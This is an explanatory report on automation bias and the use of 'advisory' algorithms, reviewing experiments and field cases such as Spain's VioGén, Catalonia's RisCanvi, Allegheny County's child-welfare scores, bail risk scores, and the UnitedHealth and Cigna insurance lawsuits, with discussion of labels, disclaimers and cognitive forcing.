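Shaw and Nave tried to change the result in two further experiments. One set a time limit, and the other paid people for correct answers and gave them immediate feedback. The payments and feedback made people override wrong answers more often, but faulty advice still reduced accuracy. Few workplaces could copy this remedy. A recruiter, for example, may never get feedback on the errors that matter most, because recruiters rarely find out that a rejected applicant would have been excellent.

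On these figures, a chatbot that was right more than 37.5% of the time would raise average accuracy, because 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. So people can follow a tool's wrong advice and still be more accurate with it on average. That is a good reason to use the tool, but not to rely on the person to catch its errors.

### Hiring and lending

University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI in hiring said they don't reject applicants without human review.

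The study behind that article, *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what such a review achieves. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people online four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. Choosing three qualified candidates therefore meant favouring one group.

For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. That share rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI's bias was more moderate, based on the bias of real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. In some conditions, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them.

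These numbers probably overstate how readily a recruiter would accept a bad recommendation. The participants weren't recruiters, and Wilson and colleagues had deliberately made the four serious candidates about equally good, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a weaker one. The experiment mostly shows that advice decides close cases. But a biased tool can do a lot of damage in close cases, and a reviewer who looks at one shortlist at a time has little chance of noticing the bias.

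*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. Some had no AI, while others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

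The researchers warned people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but the warning did not make them more selective. According to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues, people followed the advice in 55% of cases whether they had the generic AI or the fair one. That isn't high, since somebody who ignored the advice and chose at random would match it half the time.

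Some professionals also overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, and both Italians and Germans tended to prefer applicants from their own country. Human review therefore missed discrimination by the machine and also brought back some that the developers had removed. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

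### When people don't defer

Other experiments have found little or no automation bias. In two of them, participants judged teachers using a performance prediction that contradicted the other evidence. They deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert. They were more inclined to accept the prediction when it was low and the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and this tendency did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice.

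Researchers call this selective adherence. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) reports a related pattern, in which officials who deal directly with the public trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. Such officials may well reject a machine's advice when they disagree with it. But if the advice reflects a prejudice the official shares, the official's agreement does not protect the person affected by the decision.

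These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the teacher experiments tested whether people defer more to machines than to other advisers, whereas the medical trials tested whether bad advice from a machine does harm. A person who follows machines and other advisers equally would show no bias towards machines but could still approve a machine's errors.

Evidence from real work is also more reassuring than the laboratory figures. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and the doctors' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is decent evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's advice wholesale. But if that advice was usually sound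 and similar to their own, the notes would look alike whether or not they copied it, so the trial can't show how they would have handled a serious error.

The choice of denominator explains some of the remaining disagreement. The pathologists' 7% in *Stuck on Suggestions* was 38 of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that Shaw and Nave's participants accepted wrong answers 80% of the time, counting only the cases where the AI was wrong. For the same reviewers, a vendor could quote the rate across all cases and a critic could quote the higher rate across only the cases where the AI was wrong.

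### Is the pair better than either alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

People working with the AI did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the pooled experiments illustrate this. Both had the same AI accuracy and the same kind of interface.

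| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, also can't tell when the AI is wrong. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, although both are common remedies for automation bias.

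The experiments in the meta-analysis date from January 2020 to June 2023, before most of today's language models, and their results varied widely. Later trials mostly fit the pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI help improved diagnosis, but the collaboration was not automatically better than the AI alone.

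The dermatology experiment fits as well. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, an accuracy of 87.5%. The physicians who saw its answers made 128 errors, far fewer than they had made alone but more than the 92 they would have made by accepting every answer.

A person's judgement can still add something. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* drew on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either doctors or AI systems alone, because the two make different mistakes. Pooling combines diagnoses made separately. In the usual advisory setup, the person sees the machine's answer before deciding, which makes their judgement less independent.

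### Do better models make errors harder to catch?

Several of these studies used systems that are now out of date. Qazi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, and CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model from 2025. Newer models should give wrong advice less often, but it is less clear that people will spot the wrong advice that remains. Dratsch, Wilson and their colleagues made up the advice themselves, so the age of the model hardly affects their findings about human behaviour.

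No experiment seems to have varied a system's accuracy over a long period to see whether people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. It is reasonable to expect this, because reviewers get less practice at finding errors, each correct output gives them more reason to trust the next, and a strong model's mistakes may be the ones that look most convincing to an expert. The losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found where AI outperformed people are consistent with this, but those results come from comparing different tasks and people.

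The best evidence against the view that people often follow wrong advice comes from lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Twelve of these errors, or one in ten, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, which is far below the rates in the mammography experiment. The readers were pathologists who could judge the slides for themselves, so it would be risky to assume that caseworkers or recruiters do as well.

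Even if errors become harder to catch, people may be safer overall. Suppose one system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and its reviewers catch 30% of them, while a more accurate system makes 20 errors and its reviewers catch only 5%. If reviewers never overturn a correct answer, 70 errors get through with the first system and 19 with the second. The second is clearly better, but nearly all of its advantage comes from the model, since its reviewers catch just one error in 1,000 cases. A developer that can prove its model is accurate could fairly ask for lighter rules on that basis, but it would have a much weaker case for them on the grounds that a person makes the final decision.

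## What happens when agencies and companies use advisory tools on real cases?

Researchers running an experiment on automation bias know which of the machine's answers are wrong, but an agency that uses an advisory tool on real people usually doesn't. It can instead measure the time staff spend on each case or the override rate, which is the share of the tool's recommendations that staff don't follow.

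### Domestic violence scores in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports abuse, police ask her a series of questions and enter the answers into VioGén, a program that rates her risk of further abuse from none to extreme. The rating is officially a recommendation, and officers are trained to overrule it if the evidence suggests a different level of risk, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Judges can also use the rating when they consider restraining orders.

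About 8% of the women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk have reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, The New York Times found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

Those 55 deaths show that a low rating can be disastrously wrong, but they don't show how often officers should have overruled one. Of 1,000 women rated at negligible risk, about 80 report further harm. Raising every rating would give all 1,000 extra protection, which a police force with limited staff would have to take from women with higher ratings. Whether officers should have overruled more ratings therefore depends on whether they could have identified those 80 women in advance.

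AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that a 2017 study put the tool's "area under the curve" between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen woman who suffers further abuse above a randomly chosen woman who doesn't, so it puts between one in five and about one in three such pairs in the wrong order. The criminologist Juanjo Medina still calls VioGén "among the best things available". An officer who has met the woman might be able to improve on its score, so a 95% acceptance rate is a reason to suspect that officers defer to the tool. It isn't proof, because an imperfect score can still be better than the officer's own guess.

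Outsiders have found it hard to check VioGén. Eticas (2024), an organisation that audits algorithms, offered to carry out an internal audit, but it never happened. In 2021 Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with women survivors of domestic violence. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, after officials faced questions about how well it worked, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

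### Prison risk scores in Catalonia

Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Justice professionals make the final decision on parole and can disagree with the tool, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their evaluations seem to match it in the great majority of cases. Castillo Ocaranza, who has researched RisCanvi, calls it the "centerpiece" of the process that leads to a parole petition. That research found the tool about as accurate as human experts and more lenient.

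Equal accuracy alone would not produce so much agreement. If a tool and a psychologist were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would agree in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3). To agree much more often than that, they must be using the same evidence or one must be following the other. Both are plausible here, and the staff and the tool may well use the same prison records. Because the tool is more lenient than the staff, those who defer to it would probably recommend parole for more prisoners.

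The audits disagree about how good RisCanvi is. Eticas points to a study in which 42.7% of prisoners rated at medium or high risk of a violent offence did not reoffend on temporary release. The study had data on only 410 such releases, all from 2010, and a medium rating is not a clear prediction that someone will reoffend. The audit firm Dribia, which had access to justice ministry data from 2015 to 2020, found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, according to Euronews (2024). But it also found that the tool failed to identify prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison as likely to reoffend. Andrés Pueyo, who helped develop RisCanvi, objects that Eticas analysed data from 2015 and that the tool has changed substantially since.

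Sometimes there was no current advice to follow or override. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, and that 5,785 of them had no valid assessment at the time, either because nobody had assessed them or because their assessment had expired after six months. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025, but a better algorithm won't help prisoners who haven't been assessed.

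### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Officially, it supported the caseworker, but GISWatch describes it as allocating help "automatically", because the profile determined which kinds of assistance a person could apply for.

The caseworker interviewed the person at a computer, and each answer earned between 0 and 8 points. Niklas explains in *Profiling the unemployed* that the interview sounded open-ended, but the answers came from fixed lists. The question of what mainly kept the person out of work, for example, had 22 permitted answers. The program put 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

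Caseworkers could change the profile but rarely did. A Spanish police officer can compare a rating with what happens to the woman afterwards, but no later event could show a caseworker that someone belonged in profile II, because the government had invented the categories. Caseworkers therefore had little basis for an override and, with a queue of people waiting, little reason to spend time on one.

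Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds that the profiling violated data-protection standards, and a later government withdrew the profiling. The ruling did not settle whether the caseworkers or the program had been making the decisions.

### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

The most encouraging field evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county gives its child-welfare call workers a score for each report of possible abuse or neglect. The workers decide whether to "screen in" the call, which means sending a social worker to visit the family. For a time, the software miscalculated some inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare, so some of the scores the workers saw were wrong.

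*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers were more likely to screen in a call when its displayed score was too low. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the screened-in calls that displayed a score of 11 to 15 but should have scored higher.

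The workers could do this because, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains in its summary of the study, the correct family history was still in the county's data systems and they had enough autonomy to look it up and act on it. A recruiter who sees only a ranked list has no other information to check it against. The Allegheny workers would also have struggled to catch errors in the county's records themselves. If the records exaggerated the risk in poor families, for example, the score and the file would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

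De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared investigations before and after the county introduced the tool.

| Result of the investigation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Social worker opened a new case | 18% | 21% |
| Family already had an open case | 19% | 23% |
| No case opened | 63% | 56% |

Fewer families had a visit that led to nothing, which suggests that workers with the tool chose better which families to visit. But other things may have changed over the same period, and the figures exclude children whose calls the workers screened out.

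### Judges who ignore the score

Some American courts have had the opposite problem. Many give judges a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider such a score and made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that the law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly, and that even this effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Kosuke Imai and colleagues studied a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw the score in only some cases. Seeing the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions.

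Judges have good reasons to discount a score. They already know the charge and the criminal record, which supply much of what goes into it. They may also be blamed in the newspapers if they release someone who then commits a murder, but not if they detain someone who would have behaved well, because nobody can identify that defendant. A score doesn't change this imbalance. Police officers in Spain face a similar risk of blame and still accept 95% of ratings, so blame can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a score also protects the person who follows it, and judges feel less need for that protection.

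A tool that judges mostly ignore is advisory, but it can still affect defendants unequally if judges ignore it more often for some groups than for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges used to demand money bail from 60 of every 100 Black defendants at moderate risk and 55 of every 100 white defendants at the same risk. A new score recommends release without bail for all of them, and judges overrule it for 45 of every 100 Black defendants and 30 of every 100 white defendants. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them has grown from 5 percentage points to 15. An audit of the score would find no bias, because the score made the same recommendation for everyone.

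Alex Albright found this pattern in Kentucky, in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). Judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also changed their practice more than those in counties with more Black residents. Stevenson, who studied detention rather than bail conditions, found no effect on racial disparities after allowing for regional trends. The two results are compatible if geography explains much of the gap, though the effect on a Black defendant in a county where judges ignored the reform is much the same under either explanation. In Dane County, the evidence suggested differences by sex, with more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the score rated as risky.

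### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Private insurers are now defending in court their description of these tools as "advisory". UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the American public insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which compares patients leaving hospital with past patients and estimates, among other things, how long they will need to stay in a nursing facility.

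UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "data-driven care support tool". The company says about 2,000 care coordinators can approve coverage but refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians. It says only these physicians can deny coverage, and that they do so "without relying on nH Predict".

The families suing the company allege that the program replaced the physicians' judgement. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle at 91. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) also cites reporting on internal documents showing that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted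 length, which is less than five hours on a predicted stay of 20 days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

If that target existed, the program could determine who loses coverage even if the company's account is accurate. UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing a patient's stay, although the coordinators are responsible for the schedule. A coordinator under pressure to match the prediction could review a case just before the predicted date and refer it to a physician. The physician might then decide on the medical file alone, without seeing the prediction, but would see mainly patients whose cases came up for review because of it.

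The best-known figure in the case, a "90% error rate", comes from the complaint, which says that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The overall error rate would be 0.18% if all the other denials were correct and 99.98% if they were all wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true rate is probably well below 90%, but it can't be estimated from the appeals alone.

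The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) recounts an October 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth's staff took over these reviews when the program was introduced, so stricter reviewers could explain the increase just as well as deference to the program's predictions.

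No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The contract claims survived because the plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, on how it evaluated and paid the staff involved, and on its internal AI review board. The order didn't cover the source code, and the court expressly deferred deciding whether the program makes coverage decisions.

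In May 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In September it extended one deadline and told the parties to propose new dates for others, so the trial may come later.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

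Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") checks whether the insurer covers a treatment for the patient's diagnosis. A company doctor then signs the denials. One former Cigna doctor told Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), "We literally click and submit." Their article, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported from internal documents and interviews with former executives that doctors were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files.

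According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work for all the doctors together. Courthouse News reports that a single doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the same speed.

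Time per case is better evidence than an override rate of whether doctors reviewed each claim. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors weren't reviewing the claims individually. The denials might still have been correct. Applying a rule that a certain test isn't covered for a certain diagnosis may need no medical judgement, in which case the doctor's signature added only the appearance of a review.

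Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the later lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how it uses PxDx. In its formal answer to one of them, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". That position would help an insurer facing a law on automated decisions that covers only algorithms.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to continue. Cigna had argued that its plans gave it discretion to use an algorithm, but the plan terms required a "medical director" to decide whether care was necessary. Mondaq's *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge* describes the court as finding that Cigna had abused its discretion, which overstates the ruling, because at this stage a judge decides only whether the plaintiffs have stated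 a plausible claim. The judge also removed three plaintiffs whose claims, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx.

Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asking for later deadlines. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The plaintiffs proposed to file their request for a class action on 29 October. A parallel case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the merits of either case.

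In both insurance cases, the legal claims that survived depend on the company's promise that a professional would decide. An insurer that had told its customers that software would decide and that they could appeal would have been harder to sue on this ground, although other rules might have prohibited that arrangement.

### Three offices with the same override rate

A low override rate proves nothing by itself, because staff may agree with a tool that is right or defer to one that is wrong. In the symbols of the earlier arithmetic, with e for the tool's error rate and c and w for the shares of its wrong and correct outputs that reviewers reverse, the override rate is

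ec + (1 − e)w

The override rate is a single number that depends on three unknowns. The table shows three invented offices that each handle 1,000 cases and override the tool in 50 of them, or 5%, about the Spanish rate.

| Office | Tool's errors | Errors that staff reverse | Correct outputs that staff reverse | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 300 | 30 | 20 | 290 |
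| C | 50 | 5 | 45 | 90 |

Office A has a good tool and careful staff. Office B's staff approve hundreds of the tool's mistakes. Office C would make fewer errors if its staff didn't review the tool's output. A high override rate is no more informative than a low one. The Kentucky judges often departed from the default, but not always for good reasons.

To tell these offices apart, an agency could have staff record their own judgement before they see the score, as Colorado's draft rules encourage lenders to do. That would show how often staff change their judgement after seeing the score. Those changes may be improvements, so the agency also needs to know which answers were right, both when staff followed the tool and when they didn't. Records of which files staff opened, and for how long, would help show whether they reviewed the cases at all.

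The right answers are the hardest to get, because the decision often affects the outcome. If police protect a woman whom VioGén rates at extreme risk and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Similarly, if a prisoner is kept in prison, nobody can observe whether they would have reoffended if released. The fault in Allegheny County's tool was useful because it produced scores that were known to be wrong whatever happened to the family afterwards. An agency could create the same kind of evidence deliberately, but it would have to use test cases, because planting false scores in real child-abuse reports would be indefensible.

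### Does requiring a human reviewer make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that when governments allow algorithms on condition that a person oversees them, people mostly can't do the oversight required. The requirement also does harm, he says, because it lets agencies adopt tools that would otherwise look too unreliable or too controversial, and shift blame to the overseer. If a VioGén score is wrong, for example, the ministry can point out that the officer was free to overrule it.

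Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision at all and present evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way the agency plans. The public could then examine the agency's case and reject it.

The best reply to Green's view is that imperfect oversight can be much better than none. In Allegheny County, call workers caught many faulty scores that a fully automatic system would have acted on. In the insurance cases, the promise of human review also gives patients something they can legally enforce. Opponents could also argue that agencies rarely have good evidence about their existing decisions, and that demanding it only for algorithms would protect caseworkers and judges who may be worse.

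This reply shows that human oversight can work, but Green's argument doesn't depend on it never working. The Allegheny workers succeeded with correct records to consult and the freedom to act on them, and an agency could check in advance whether its own staff have both. The Polish caseworkers had the formal freedom but little to consult. The enforceable promise also doesn't help much if enforcement takes as long as it has for the Lokken family, who sued in 2023 and may not reach trial until the end of 2027. On these facts, Green's demand for evidence looks reasonable, at least for decisions as serious as parole or police protection. For a tool that sorts routine paperwork, gathering the evidence could cost more than the errors it prevents.

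## Does the word "advisory" itself change how people use a system?

The police officers, caseworkers and judges in the previous section could all overrule the tools they used. Measuring whether the word "advisory" has an effect beyond that power requires an experiment that changes only the label and keeps the output and the reviewer the same. Such experiments are rare, and none seems to have compared "advisory" with "decision" directly. But researchers have tested similar contrasts, such as those between a recommendation and a warning flag, and between an AI "tool" and an AI "employee".

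### A recommendation or a flag

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

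Some participants also saw a language model's output. One group received it as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", and another received the same output as a flag for risk of violence. The researchers used two models and had trained one of them to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

The table shows how much the model's advice to call the police raised the odds that participants did so. An odds ratio of 1 means the advice had no effect. If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, advice with an odds ratio of 2.82 raises that to about 55%.

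| Participants and model | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 (not significant) |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 (not significant) |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 (not significant) |

Without AI, neither group treated the men differently by race or religion. With the biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, but there was no significant difference with the biased flags.

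A person made the final decision in every group, so a vendor could have called all of these versions advisory. The important difference was whether the screen named an action. But non-experts seem to have gained little from the flags, even when the model was unbiased.

Real courts provide similar evidence. Kentucky's judges already had access to risk scores before the 2011 reform added its recommendation of lenient bail. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) uses this change to separate the recommendation's effect from the score's. For defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, the recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. This is compatible with the small rise in releases that Stevenson found, because a defendant can get easier bail terms without being released sooner.

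Albright estimates that judges used the scores in about 80% of cases before the reform required it, and adjusts for the rest. Albright also checks the results for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, because judges learn almost nothing new from their scores. Among them, lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright attributes this to liability. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone can share the blame if the release goes badly. If this is right, advice can change a decision without changing what the judge believes about the defendant.

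Both results support the distinction in the European Commission's draft guidelines between giving general information to an official and recommending how to decide a case. They give much less support to any rule that depends on whether the vendor calls the recommendation "advisory".

### Tool or employee

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 personnel and finance managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. The documents were the same whether the managers read that they came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

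On average, describing the system as a "tool" or an "AI employee" made no significant difference to any main outcome. But among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on an organisation chart, review accuracy was 0.44 with the "tool" and about 0.07 lower with the "AI employee", on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both missed errors and false alarms. With the "AI employee", these managers also assigned themselves 9 percentage points less of the responsibility and were 22 points more likely to ask for a further review. That review might catch some of the missed errors if someone carried it out.

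This is weak evidence for a general effect of labels. About 23% of managers in the original survey worked at such companies, so if the share was similar in the experiment, only about 60 managers from these companies saw each description. Besides the label, the descriptions differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors with the "AI employee" but omits that the effect was limited to one subgroup.

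A label can also change people's opinion of advice without changing how they use it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, but relied on it just as much and were equally accurate. Surveys of trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing how people use advice in their work.

### Names for driving systems

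Most evidence on product names comes from such surveys. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports on a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers, each of whom answered questions about two of five Level 2 driving systems. They were told the systems' names but not who made them. IIHS, the American road-safety institute that ran the survey, reports in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) that 48% of drivers asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. For each of the other names, the figure was 33% or lower. Six per cent thought they could nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems.

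Autopilot was already famous, so some answers may reflect what people had heard about Tesla's cars rather than the word itself. The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes an experiment that avoided this problem by using invented names. All 90 drivers learned to use the same Cadillac system. Half learned it as "AutonoDrive", from materials that stressed convenience and what the system could do. The other half learned it as "DriveAssist", from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both sets of materials were accurate and included all the important safety information.

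On a 31-mile motorway drive, the AutonoDrive group spent more time with their hands off the wheel and feet away from the pedals. They were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly switched off. Many believed the system could detect hazards that, according to their training materials, it could not.

This study is the best evidence that modest language makes people more careful, and it measured drivers' behavior as well as their beliefs. But the researchers changed the name and the training together, so we can't tell how much the name contributed. A carmaker that renames its system but keeps its old advertisements shouldn't expect the same benefit.

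### Disclaimers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate measures. They recruited 400 people online to answer difficult logic questions from the American law-school entrance test and to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers made sure much of the advice was wrong.

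One group saw the plain advice. Another also saw a reminder to verify the information. A third saw the model's less certain words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw an argument that left out the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table covers logic questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
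|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer was the only measure that significantly improved the ratio between following right advice and following wrong advice, and it took readers hardly any extra time. It did not significantly improve that ratio in the bean task, and final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups. Each participant answered only four questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that people who see the same message every day may stop noticing it.

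*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people and found that the position of a disclaimer made no significant difference to how much they said it influenced them. That measure is doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 for a banner at the top. Some respondents commented, plausibly, that an AI that admits its limits seems more honest and therefore more trustworthy.

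The disclaimer that worked in the logic task told people to check the answer. "For advisory purposes only" gives no such instruction, and it may be useful mainly in court.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they accept a machine's answer, for example by delaying the advice or leaving out the final answer. In the best-known study, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues concluded that such measures can reduce over-reliance.

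In the bean task in Bo and colleagues' experiment, leaving out the answer cut the rate at which people followed bad advice from 85% to 57%, but it also cut the rate for helpful advice from 91% to 67%. These figures count any movement towards the advice as following it. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken over the original question. All three interventions made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate.

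Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the system is right. Suppose a reviewer disagrees with a system in 1,000 cases and the system is right in 900 of them. At the rates in the table, leaving out the answer would stop the reviewer from adopting 19 wrong answers but make them reject 72 more right ones. People followed right advice less often on the logic questions, but that could have been chance, and they would probably trust a better system more. Still, a measure that only makes people more suspicious becomes less useful as models improve, unless following wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting right advice.

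Some of these measures may backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give to language models in decisions, cites work in which cognitive forcing worsened automation bias, and mentions doctors growing tired of alerts.

The simplest forcing measure is to ask people to decide before they see the output. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone first answered alone, but those who then saw plain advice switched to wrong answers more than half the time. Asking for an initial answer may therefore be more useful for measuring the machine's influence than for reducing it.

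In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 clinicians. The AI gave its diagnosis either before or after the clinician did, then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources, so going first gave the clinicians no visible advantage.

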